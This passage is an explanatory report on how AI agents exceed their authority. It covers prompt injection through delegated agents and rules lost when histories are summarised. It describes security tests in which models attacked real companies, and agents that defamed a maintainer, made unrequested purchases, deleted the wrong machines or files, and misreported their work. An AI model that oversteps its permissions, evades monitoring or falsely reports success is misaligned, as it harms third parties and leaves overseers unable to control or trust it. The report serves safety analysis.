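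When an agent is built on a language model, the request can come from someone other than a user. The agent receives its principal's instructions as text, and it also reads emails and web pages as text. An outsider can therefore hide an instruction in an email in the hope that the agent will follow it. This is called prompt injection.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces how such an instruction can pass through several agents. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent, but leaves out the condition that the task is read-only. The finance agent's credential is valid, so the payment system accepts it and pays. The system can identify which program is calling, but it can't detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

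*DelegateGuard* (2026) argues that prompt injection is only part of the cause of such failures, and that the deeper problem is that a subtask receives more authority than it needs and keeps it for too long. The invoice example supports this, because the stranger's text could not have caused a payment if the finance agent had only had permission to read.

Requests can also come from other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes an agent that lacks permission for an action and asks another agent that has it. Developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind a prompt, so the second agent tends to treat the request as approved. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) points out that an attacker who has taken over a minor agent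 can exploit this by forging a message to a more powerful one. In some systems, an agent could also start a new agent with wider permissions and give it the forbidden task. If someone shuts down an agent that has started others, those others may keep running with permissions that nobody is monitoring.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes that every agent in a chain be able to prove cryptographically that its authority traces back to a human. In the invoice case, the proof would lead back to a user who had granted permission to read. It would prevent the payment only if the payment system checked both who had granted the authority and what it covered.

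The same paper describes a confused deputy as a case where "the agent is authorized; the use is not intended". That description counts an agent as authorised if it holds the credential. In this report's terms, the payment was unauthorised, because the user had asked for a summary and the finance agent's credential gave it only technical access.

### When the rule exists only as text: the Tencent experiment

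Many limits on agents exist only as sentences in their instructions, like Lemkin's code freeze. An agent can lose such a sentence during a long task, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once and the software around it eventually replaces the history with a summary. The summary can cover the goal and the progress so far, and appear complete, but leave out "do not publish without my confirmation".

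Ying and colleagues, who work at a security laboratory of the Chinese technology company Tencent, tested what agents do after such a loss. They gave five models tasks in a simulated workplace, covering 16 kinds of work such as sorting email, issuing refunds and restoring cloud services. None of the tasks involved an attacker or a malicious instruction. The agent always had an acceptable way to finish, which could be to report that it was blocked and ask for help. The researchers varied three things independently:

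- whether the task was urgent
- whether, partway through, a summary without the rules replaced the history
- whether a tool for an unauthorised action became available

A run counted as a violation only if an unauthorised action changed something in the simulated workplace, so attempts that the system blocked did not count. Ying and colleagues call a violation "loss of control", but in this report's terms it is an unauthorised action that took effect. Some violations were also a loss of control in this report's sense, because in one kind of work agents published a software release after a signal to stop.

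Of the 1,800 runs, 1,200 covered every combination of the three factors in six kinds of work. The table shows the share of runs with a violation. Each cell covers 300 runs and combines urgent and ordinary tasks.

| | No unauthorised action available | Unauthorised action available |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules still in the text** | 0% | 9.33% |
| **Rules missing from the summary** | 0% | 55% |

The left-hand column contains only zeros because an agent with no unauthorised action available cannot take one, even if rules are missing from its instructions. The study's finding is in the right-hand column. When an unauthorised action was available, agents took it about six times as often if the rules were missing (55% against 9.33%). Ying and colleagues emphasise an interaction of 45.7 percentage points between missing rules and an available action, but this is simply the difference between those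 two rates, since the left-hand column is fixed at zero.

Urgency had a smaller effect. When the rules were missing and an unauthorised action was available, the violation rate rose from 49.3% in ordinary tasks to 60.7% in urgent ones, though one of the five models committed slightly fewer violations when tasks were urgent.

The researchers then ran 250 trials in ten new kinds of urgent work, with the rules missing and an unauthorised action available. Agents committed violations in 62% of the trials. The rate ranged from 30% for hy4-preview to 92% for minimax-m2.7 across models, and from 20% for granting account access to 100% for dealing with a failed software release across tasks. When the researchers repeated all 250 trials with the rules in place, the agents committed none.

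The last 100 runs tested whether summarising itself caused the violations. The researchers gave agents doing four of the ten kinds of work a summary that kept the rules, and again there were no violations. When the summary omitted the rules, the violation rate for the same kinds of work was 87%. Those runs are already included in the 62%, and their rate is higher because these four kinds of work had the most violations.

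The failing agents could no longer see the rule, so it would be wrong to say they ignored it. In the failed software release, the original instruction was to prepare a plan for returning to the previous version but not carry it out, and to wait for the person in charge of the release if a check failed. The agents had only a summary, which described the objective as recovering the service and mentioned that a direct rollback was available. An employee who came on shift and found only that note might well have rolled the release back too.

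The summary in this example also changed the task from preparing a plan to recovering the service, so some of the violations may be due to the new wording rather than the missing rules. In the researchers' comparison, however, no agent violated the rules when the summary stated the same new objective but kept them. Keeping the rules was therefore enough to prevent the violations, though the new wording may still have contributed to them.

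The experiment best shows what agents do by default when they can take a consequential action and nothing they can read forbids it, and this differs between models. In one task, the agents had to recommend what to do about accounts involved in coordinated abuse, and the summary omitted the rule against suspending them. In the runs the researchers describe, hy4-preview asked the policy lead for approval, while deepseek-v4-flash suspended five accounts.

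Ying and colleagues deliberately left the rules out of the summaries, so their experiment doesn't show how often summaries drop rules in ordinary use. Agents also violated rules they could still read in 28 of 300 runs in the first six kinds of work. This never happened in the ten later kinds, and the researchers don't explain why. Some of the runs were also short. In the rollback example, the decision came on the third turn, so a rule that stayed in the text was never far from the decision.

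### Security tests that reached real systems

In 2026, agents in much longer runs exceeded their authority on real systems. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents from its cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine in a fictional scenario. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment gave it access. None of the instructions specified which systems were part of the exercise.

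| Model | What it did to real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company with almost the same name as the fictional target; in the most aggressive run, it copied users' data and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
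| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' systems after its own target had shut down | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside organisation's system and read one person's information | It used up its computing allowance |

In July, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew about as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to have mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It has since withdrawn this explanation, saying that the explanation relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now also blames "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way favoured continuing, and "recklessness", meaning that they pursued the task even when this could cause harm.

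The evidence for bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the results it had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies classified 79% of them as likely to come from real systems. During the incident, that conclusion clearly appeared in the model's written reasoning after only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the systems were real. At one decision point, this raised the share of replays in which the model's output included a statement that the systems might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the stronger signs.

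Opus 4.7 made a different error. In its reasoning, it correctly identified the company as real, but treated it as part of the exercise because the name matched and it could reach the company from the test network. It took technical access as evidence of authority. Anthropic's replays support this reading. The model acted against the company in about 69% of unaltered replays. Adding a registration record that showed an established business made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read data. A note from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero.

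Opus 4.7 could also reason about authority when asked about it. When researchers asked whether it had permission to access the system, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted that permission and whether it covered a real company's production system, it always conceded that it had no permission. Unprompted, it questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays.

Reminders of a limit quickly become less effective. The researchers inserted a message into the Mythos 5 run saying that only systems named in the task were in scope. When this was the last thing the model read before its next step, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays. The rate fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the message, and to 40% after three turns. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. Ying and colleagues' agents kept to their rules far more reliably, but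 they hadn't already spent hours breaking them. The replays began from a record of the model's own misconduct, which Anthropic acknowledges may have encouraged it to continue. A reminder at the start of a task might remain effective for longer.

Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise but still often acted harmfully. Claude Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. These rates probably overstate the danger, because the testing software tries to provoke misbehaviour. The newer models also acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case.

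Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as planned. But isolation cannot be the whole answer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI's agents broke through their isolation and coordinated the Hugging Face attack on an unsanctioned message board. Google's Gemini entered three real organisations' systems during a test in May. Google said that Gemini stopped each time, but Raftari notes that it did so only after gaining access.

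### What narrows the gap, and at what cost

Reducing an agent's access is the most dependable remedy because it works however the agent reasons. A token that could only manage web domains could not have harmed PocketOS's database. Security engineers call this principle least privilege, and it dates back at least to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. But someone has to know in advance what a task will require, and much of an agent's value comes from working out the steps itself. If the limits are too tight, the work stops until someone widens them, and a user who has to do this several times in a morning will be tempted to grant full access.

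Agents should also have their own identities and permissions, as Reid and colleagues recommend, rather than work under shared credentials or their principal's. An agent with its own account could not take an engineer's place under a two-person rule. A separate account also makes it possible to tell afterwards whether the person or the agent made a change.

When one agent delegates to another, Reid and colleagues propose narrowing the authority at each step and checking it again before every privileged action, because it may have changed since the task began. They would also limit how long an agent can run, so that one whose supervisor has been terminated eventually shuts down. However, each check takes time and depends on an up-to-date record of who has authorised what. A permission that expires halfway through a data transfer can leave both the old and the new system incomplete. Expiry also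 has to cover everything the agent has obtained, including saved copies like those in the Copilot case.

Some limits depend on what an action means in its context, so a program outside the agent has to assess each action. Anthropic's coding product includes a program that does this before proposed actions run. Anthropic tested it on the records of three of its incidents and found that it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. The program was instructed to allow normal exercises, and the research model's run looked unusually like one. After a block, Mythos 5 often tried something similar, though the program usually blocked that too.

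Anthropic doesn't use this program in its cybersecurity tests, because it would block too much of what the tests are meant to measure. The protection was therefore missing where the agents were most likely to need it. Any organisation whose agents do legitimate work that resembles misconduct must also choose between blocking some of that work and going without the protection.

Written rules are still worth having, if only because they take little effort to write. Ying and colleagues recommend that summaries preserve permissions, prohibitions and approval requirements, even when they shorten everything else. But agents in their experiment sometimes broke rules they could read, which is one more reason to enforce the most important rules outside the agent.

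It also helps to give agents an acceptable way to give up. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with an instruction that it could end an impossible task without penalty, the model always ended the task within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. But agents given this option may abandon tasks they could have completed. About 19% of the episodes of biased reasoning that Anthropic flagged in Mythos 5's training involved a made-up excuse to give up.

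Access rules are good at enforcing limits such as "prepare the rollback but do not carry it out", because preparing and carrying out are different operations and an administrator can permit one without the other. They are poor at limiting what an agent does with an operation it needs. *DelegateGuard* proves that, in delegated tasks, narrowing authority at each step prevents agents from sending data to unapproved destinations, widening their own permissions or reusing revoked ones. It also proves that a permission system that ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends cannot prevent leaks through a channel that the agent is allowed to use and outsiders can observe.

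Suppose an agent is allowed to email a firm's clients. A permission system can check that the recipient is a client, but that check will let through both an invoice and an email revealing the prices the firm charges one of that client's competitors. To stop the second email, a person or another system has to read it and check its contents against what the client is allowed to see.

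## How can an authorised action still be one that nobody intended?

An agent may email a client a competitor's prices using only the permissions its principal gave it, even though the principal didn't want that email sent. Explaining such failures requires separating what the principal said, what the principal wanted and what the agent was aiming at. An agent's aim is the result it chose its actions to achieve. Authority rests mainly on what the principal said, and people never put many of their wants into words, so an agent can stay within its authority and still do something nobody wanted.

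### How instructions, wishes and aims come apart

An instruction may have several readings. Wang and colleagues recount that an Asian student at MIT asked the image tool Playground AI to make her headshot look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. Her request didn't specify which features of the picture should change.

In other cases the wording is clear enough, but the agent lacks a fact that the principal takes for granted. Wang and colleagues also describe a user who asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that can work with the files on a person's computer, to clean up a desktop. A folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. In the Tencent experiment, the principal had stated the rules and a summary dropped them, whereas few people would think to state a rule against deleting their family photographs.

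An agent can also satisfy a goal as stated without doing what was intended. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses a video recommender that earns a point whenever the user watches. It scores equally well with videos the user likes and with addictive ones, so nothing in its goal favours the helpful choice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from real use in which GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that an equation had passed a computed check. The script behind this statement assigned the known answer instead of calculating it. According to OpenAI's monitoring, the model knew that it had not done the calculation, so it was also being deceptive.

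Steps that are each acceptable can add up to a bad result. For three weeks, a Claude agent ran a vending business in an office. Any shopkeeper may grant a discount, and no single discount would have ruined the business, but customers kept persuading the agent to cut prices and give things away until the business went broke.

To limit such accumulation, *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military agents. Each action has a score from 0 to 1 for how hard it is to undo, and the agent must pause for a person to renew its authorisation when the total reaches a set limit. In Sahoo's invented scenario, each drone's limit is 5, so a drone could take four completely irreversible actions without pausing. The budget would therefore need a separate rule for single grave actions. Someone must also score each action in advance, although its harm may depend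 on what the agent does next.

### When does an agent intend an outcome?

Many researchers avoid saying that an AI system intends anything. Ward and colleagues offer a definition that needs no assumptions about the system's inner life beyond what it believes and what it counts as good. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if obtaining it is part of why the agent chose the action. To test this, imagine that some other action were certain to produce the same outcome. The agent intended the outcome if

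**value of the chosen action ≤ value of the other action, given that it also produces the outcome**

An agent may act for several reasons, none of them enough on its own. The full definition therefore allows a set of outcomes, provided that no smaller part of the set would satisfy the comparison. This condition excludes effects that made no difference to the choice.

A hypothetical agent has to free up space on a full disk. It gains 10 points for freeing the space and loses 1 for each command it runs. Deleting an old folder takes one command, so it scores 9 points, while doing nothing scores 0. The folder contains family photographs, but losing them doesn't affect the score.

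If doing nothing were also certain to free the space, it would earn 10 points, more than the 9 for acting, so the agent intended to free the space. If doing nothing were certain to destroy the photographs, it would still earn 0, so the agent did not intend to destroy them. Whether their loss was a foreseen side effect or an accident depends on whether the agent knew they were there.

Suppose that a backup program has locked the folder, and the agent issues a second command that stops the backup. If the backup were certain to stop anyway, the agent could skip that command and do just as well. The agent therefore intended to stop the backup, as a means to an end.

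| Kind of effect | In the example | What would help next time |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended as a means** | The agent stops the backup to unlock the folder | Forbid the step and offer another route to the goal |
| **Foreseen side effect** | The agent has seen the photographs and deletes them anyway | Make their loss count, through instructions or training |
| **Accident** | The agent never looked inside the folder | Have it list the contents before it deletes anything |

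The remedies work in different cases. A list of the folder's contents would prevent the accident, but it would not stop an agent that already knew about the photographs and gave them no weight. If an administrator protects the photographs, that agent has no reason to work around the protection, because it gains nothing from their loss. If the administrator instead blocks a step that an agent intends as a means, the agent has a reason to look for another way to the same result. A recycle bin would help whatever the agent knew or wanted.

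The definition covers only what lawyers call direct intent. Legal systems can also treat an almost certain side effect as intended, so an effect that is unintended under the definition is not necessarily excusable. The agent's intention is separate from the principal's, so the agent can intend an action that the principal did not want.

An overseer rarely knows how an agent scores outcomes, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test, in which the tester brings about the outcome in advance and sees whether the agent changes course. They apply it to earlier research on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the far right of each level. When the researchers put the coin right in front of an agent trained on such levels, the agent still headed for the far end. It had learned to reach the end of the level, and its success at collecting coins in training had concealed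 this.

The test is less reliable for language models. GPT-4 translated instructions for making the explosive C-4 from French into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. By the test, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may instead not have recognised what the text was about until the user named C-4, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Telling a model that an outcome is already settled can also change what it believes or how it weighs its goals. The test is guaranteed to agree with the definition of intent only for an agent that responds optimally to every change in its situation, which language models do only approximately.

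*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes an "intention quotient", a graded measure of how intentional an agent's behaviour was, for use after the event. It may suit cases with mixed evidence, such as the two that follow.

### Operator and the eggs

Operator was an early OpenAI agent that used its own web browser. In an article republished by the NZ Herald, Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post describes asking it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He gave it his address and logged it in to his grocery delivery services, but did not think about the credit cards saved in those accounts.

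Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, which had a minimum order of $20. Fowler said it could add more eggs to see the final price, but it moved on to Instacart. He left his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, and fees and a tip brought the total to about $31.

Fowler wanted to know a price. It's less clear what Operator was trying to do, and he could not establish why it bought the eggs. Ward and colleagues' test would be to repeat the task with a dozen eggs already on their way to him. If Operator no longer bought any, it had probably been trying to get him eggs because it mistook his question for an order. If it still bought them, it might have gone through the checkout to find the final price and completed the purchase by mistake. A clearer instruction might have prevented the misreading, but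 not an accidental purchase.

Fowler's request did not include buying anything, so the purchase was arguably unauthorised as well. A photo caption in the excerpt kept by the AI Incident Database states that Operator ordered the eggs "without permission". But a human assistant given the same request, an address and a wallet might also have bought the eggs. Neither Fowler's request nor the permission he gave made clear whether Operator could buy them.

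Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase. That request would have stopped the order, whatever had caused it. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator had made a mistake and "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

### The attack on a maintainer

The second agent had much wider authority. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to the code of Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project requires a human in the loop for new contributions and had reserved this task for beginners. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about his supposed prejudice (Willison, 2026).

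The agent's principal came forward anonymously later that month, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The principal's statement appears in a further post by Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and the principal also told it to blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported comments on its proposals, the principal usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The principal denies ordering the attack or seeing it before publication.

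If this account is true, the agent had authority to publish blog posts and answer criticism without asking. A file describing its personality contained instructions to have strong opinions, to "call things out" and not to "stand down". Nearly everything was described as "fair game", except that the agent was not to be "an asshole". The attack arguably broke that rule, but permissions could not have enforced it.

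The principal may not have written all of these instructions, because the agent was allowed to edit the file. The principal does not know when the line about not standing down was added. An agent that can rewrite its instructions can move them further from what its principal said, even if nobody gives it a new order.

Shambaugh believes the post was meant to shame him into accepting the code. If so, the agent intended to damage his reputation as a means to that end, even if the principal did not intend it. Accepting the code would then have removed the reason for the attack. If the agent was instead mainly acting out its combative personality, the next disagreement might have provoked another post, and changing the file would be the better remedy.

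Alternatively, the principal may have intended the attack. Shambaugh's personal estimates are a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the principal directed or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. He cites 59 hours of unbroken activity, which included the code, the attack and a later apology, as evidence that the agent acted on its own. Against this, the principal is anonymous, nobody else has the agent's full logs, and the agent kept running for six days after the attack. The principal's only reported reaction to the criticism was to tell the agent to "act more professional".

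### How often do agents go beyond what people wanted?

Both cases are boundary violations, the largest of Wang and colleagues' categories, with 261 of their 695 incidents. Boundary violations made up about 38% of incidents at both low autonomy (170 incidents) and high autonomy (91). The category includes both unauthorised and unintended actions because it depends on what users understood they had delegated, which may differ both from what they permitted and from what they wanted.

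The 261 incidents also include cases in which users could not tell what an agent had access to. Snapchat's chatbot, for instance, told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. The researchers coded what news reports showed and did not infer anyone's intentions. The incidents are therefore evidence that people often report agents overstepping, but they are not a count of unintended actions.

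Developers have begun to measure such actions directly. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI placed simulated user changes in a coding agent's way and tested whether it could finish its task without overwriting them. The table gives OpenAI's scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
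| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The last column matters because an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score in the middle one. Sol did slightly worse than its predecessor at protecting the user's changes, and no better at protecting them while completing the task. OpenAI previously relied on extra cautionary instructions for this test, but trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them. The tasks are deliberately difficult, so these scores don't show how often agents overwrite people's work in ordinary use.

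In another test, closer to ordinary use, OpenAI took records of its own staff's coding sessions, restarted them partway through with either GPT-5.5 or Sol, and had another model simulate the tools' responses. An automated monitor then rated the agent's behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not have expected and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 requires a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI has not seen Sol reach it.

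Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, though OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. Monitoring of Sol's use inside OpenAI showed increases of similar size, which makes it less likely that the simulation caused the result. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to eagerness to finish and to a permissive reading of instructions, in which the model treats anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence also contributes, especially when users have it reason at length or tell it to keep going.

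In one case from OpenAI's internal use, a user authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. When Sol could not find them where it looked, it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost.

Level 3 measures unintended behaviour fairly directly, since it depends on what a user would expect and object to. But a model judges this on behalf of an imagined reasonable user, and the level also includes unauthorised actions. The actions on the virtual machines were both unintended and unauthorised. The rates come from use by OpenAI's staff, who often choose the highest reasoning settings, and may not apply to other users. In August, OpenAI released an updated Sol in ChatGPT but kept its coding agent, Codex,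 on the July version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026).

Many other safety benchmarks test whether agents obey harmful instructions or fall for hidden ones. Wang and colleagues point out that such tests would miss a case like the lost photographs, where the agent misread an ordinary request. Sahoo proposes measuring misreadings themselves. Before deployment, people would write instructions and record what they mean by each, and testers would score the distance between that meaning and the agent's interpretation from 0 to 1:

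**alignment score = 1 − average distance**

An agent that interpreted 97 of 100 instructions perfectly and completely misread the other three would score 0.97. The score would be the same whether the three errors were about a report's font or about which machines to delete, so testers would also have to weigh errors by their consequences.

### When should an agent ask?

Sol could have asked which machines the user meant, and Operator could have asked whether Fowler wanted to buy. A question is worth asking when

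**chance of a misreading × cost of acting on it > cost of asking**

Suppose an agent is about to delete a machine, and there is a 2% chance that it has picked the wrong one and would destroy ten hours of work. The expected loss is 12 minutes, so the agent should ask the user first, even if that takes two minutes of the user's time. If the agent is unsure which of two names to give a file, and there is a 20% chance of a mistake that takes a minute to fix, the expected loss is 12 seconds, so it should choose without asking.

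This rule's weakness is that the agent has to estimate the chance that it has misread an instruction. An agent that has confidently misunderstood will put that chance near zero and see no reason to ask. Developers can avoid relying on this estimate by requiring confirmation for certain kinds of action, however sure the agent is, as OpenAI did with Operator.

In Fowler's week of testing, Operator asked often, but mostly when it lacked something it needed to continue, such as a password. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* likewise describes an agent that returns control to the user when it gets stuck. Operator was not stuck at the Instacart checkout, because it had a card and could place the order. Sol did hit an obstacle when the machines were missing, but it worked around it. Being stuck is therefore a poor trigger for questions, and it becomes a worse one as agents get better at working around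 obstacles.

In OpenAI's tests, more recent models usually ask before taking risky actions. Sol scored 0.98 for confirming financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for confirmations in general. If the 0.98 score meant a 98% chance of asking before each purchase, independently of the others, an agent would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of skipping at least one confirmation in 50 purchases. Software that blocks payment until the user consents would prevent this.

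Asking questions also has drawbacks. Fowler considered the constant pauses one of Operator's biggest limitations, and MJ Rathbun's principal told the agent to stop asking. OpenAI treats needless requests for permission as a fault in their own right and has a test environment for detecting agents that use them to avoid work. An agent trained to ask less may also fail to ask when it should, so it makes sense to measure both needless and missing questions on the same tasks.

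### Why an approved plan does not settle what happens

Plan review replaces many small questions with a single review before work begins. The agent describes what it is going to do, and the principal corrects any misunderstanding. This is a good way to catch an ambiguous request early. If Operator had presented a plan that ended with "buy the eggs", Fowler would have struck out the last step.

But a plan is only more text for the agent to interpret. Sahoo notes that an agent which alternates between reasoning and acting can reinterpret an instruction at every reasoning step before carrying it out. The plan also depends on what the agent knew when it wrote it. In effect, the user who named three virtual machines had approved a precise plan, which failed when Sol could not find them. Sol kept the goal of cleaning up three machines but changed the part of the plan that the user cared about most.

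Software outside the agent can tie an approval to particular objects. For example, it could check each deletion against an approved list of machines and reject any command aimed at a machine not on the list, so the agent would have to submit a new plan. This works only if the plan names the machines. A plan to "clean up unused machines" leaves the agent to decide which ones are unused, so the user approves that decision before the agent makes it. Detailed plans are safer in this respect, but they take longer to read, and long tasks rarely go as planned. It is therefore more practical to require exact approval only for steps that are hard to undo.

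Approving the agent's plan in advance would not have protected Shambaugh, even though the agent would have followed it. A plan to "write a blog post about the rejected contribution" would have looked harmless. The harm was in the wording, which did not exist until the agent wrote it, so the principal would have had to read the finished post before it went online to catch it.

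## Why does information about an agent's actions fail to reach the people responsible?

MJ Rathbun's principal said they never saw the blog post before it went online. Even an alert and competent overseer can be unaware of an action if information about it doesn't reach them. People also overlook problems they can see, but that has different causes and needs different remedies.

### Work in the background: the Cowork deletion

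Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*. The agent also deleted her family photographs. Cowork users pick a folder for the agent to work in and type instructions into a chat window, as dev.ua explains. The agent deleted the photographs outside that window, in the terminal, where a computer runs typed commands. Davidov believes the agent was trying to rename the folder of photographs.

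Files deleted through the terminal bypass the Trash, so the first place most people would look was empty. Apple's online storage, iCloud, had already synchronised the desktop and no longer showed the photographs either. Davidov eventually restored them through an iCloud recovery feature with help from Apple support, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*. The clearest notice of what had happened came from the agent, in a message quoted by Futurism admitting that its script had deleted the folder, which had been mistaken for a separate, empty one.

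A live list of the agent's commands might not have saved the photographs. It would have shown a command to delete a folder, and if the agent had explained the command, it would have described the folder as empty. The file system could have shown how many files the folder held and their dates, which would have exposed the mistake. So even before an agent acts, an overseer needs some information from a source other than the agent.

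Wang and colleagues call this problem limited visibility, meaning that users can't tell what an agent is doing, has done or will do next. They found it in 38 of their 695 incidents, 19 at low autonomy (about 4% of incidents at that level) and 19 at high autonomy (about 8%). At low autonomy, users usually missed a single action or setting. For instance, Meta's AI app published personal conversations in a public feed without users fully realising it. At high autonomy, users lost track of a whole course of work. Like the study's other counts, these figures don't show whether autonomy makes the problem more common, and they are especially likely to omit hidden actions.

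### Actions missing from the log, and actions still to come

In Portland, a woman's Amazon Alexa recorded a private conversation and sent it to one of her husband's employees. The device gave no sign that anything had happened, so the couple might never have known if the employee had not told them.

AI developers have had similar gaps. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's system for monitoring its models' written reasoning was not running. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the system would probably have caught the activity. This is OpenAI's own judgement about a hypothetical case, but there is no doubt that the system was not running.

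Such a gap can exist even when reported coverage is high. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that less than 0.1% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents escaped monitoring, mostly in custom or local set-ups. That figure covered coding work, but the Hugging Face attack took place during an evaluation. As a share of traffic, it also gives a break-in no more weight than a routine edit. METR found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026, and OpenAI now monitors all tool use by its GPT-6 Astra models inside the company and pages staff who can stop a run, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

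Some actions go unseen because the agent has queued them but not yet carried them out. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who reached the dashboard of a cryptocurrency trading agent and used deceptive prompts to make it move funds. Nobody saw the queued instructions until 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200, had left the wallet. Someone might have been able to cancel the transfers if a list of them, with amounts and recipients, had been sent somewhere the attacker couldn't reach.

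Many agents have no such queue, because they choose each step as they go. Some products display a "live plan" instead, but it can change at any moment, so only the tool call reliably shows the next step.

### Summaries and self-reports

Someone who delegates a long task usually reads the agent's report at the end. A report can be accurate and still leave out the step that matters. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026) describes an agent that analysed videos of fruit flies in a biology laboratory. To compare how fast the flies moved with a light on and with it off, the agent had to average each fly's speeds and then average across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all.

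That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers first counted the run as a success and discovered the shortcut only when they read the record of the agent's actions. With another fly, the agent could have produced a wrong answer in an equally tidy file.

Many reports are also inaccurate. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports with the records of the work behind them. The reports came from randomly chosen sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. The researchers counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they supported. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%), including 100 with two or more.

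The researchers also examined 339 claims that agents had conceded or corrected after a user objected. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the changes to the wrong copy of the project. The merge and the tests were real, which made the false claim more convincing.

The errors behind the 37% figure vary widely in seriousness. One of the conceded claims was a minor miscount, in which the agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten. The results also may not apply to all agents. According to *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), about 95% of the model responses labelled in SWE-chat came from Anthropic's Claude models, and all the developers in the collection had agreed to share their logs.

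Tang and colleagues searched 20,574 coding sessions, including some from SWE-chat, for episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. They found 16,118 episodes, and in 23% of them the agent had inaccurately reported its own work. Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes became rarer per user message, but the share involving inaccurate reports grew. This may be partly because developers shifted towards agents run from a command line, where misreporting makes up a larger share of the problems. The rise was not statistically significant within command-line sessions alone or within code-editor sessions alone.

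Tang and colleagues' study also leaves out every false report that the developer believed. Yang and colleagues' sample of 435 is better evidence on this point, because their annotators checked the reports whether or not anyone had complained.

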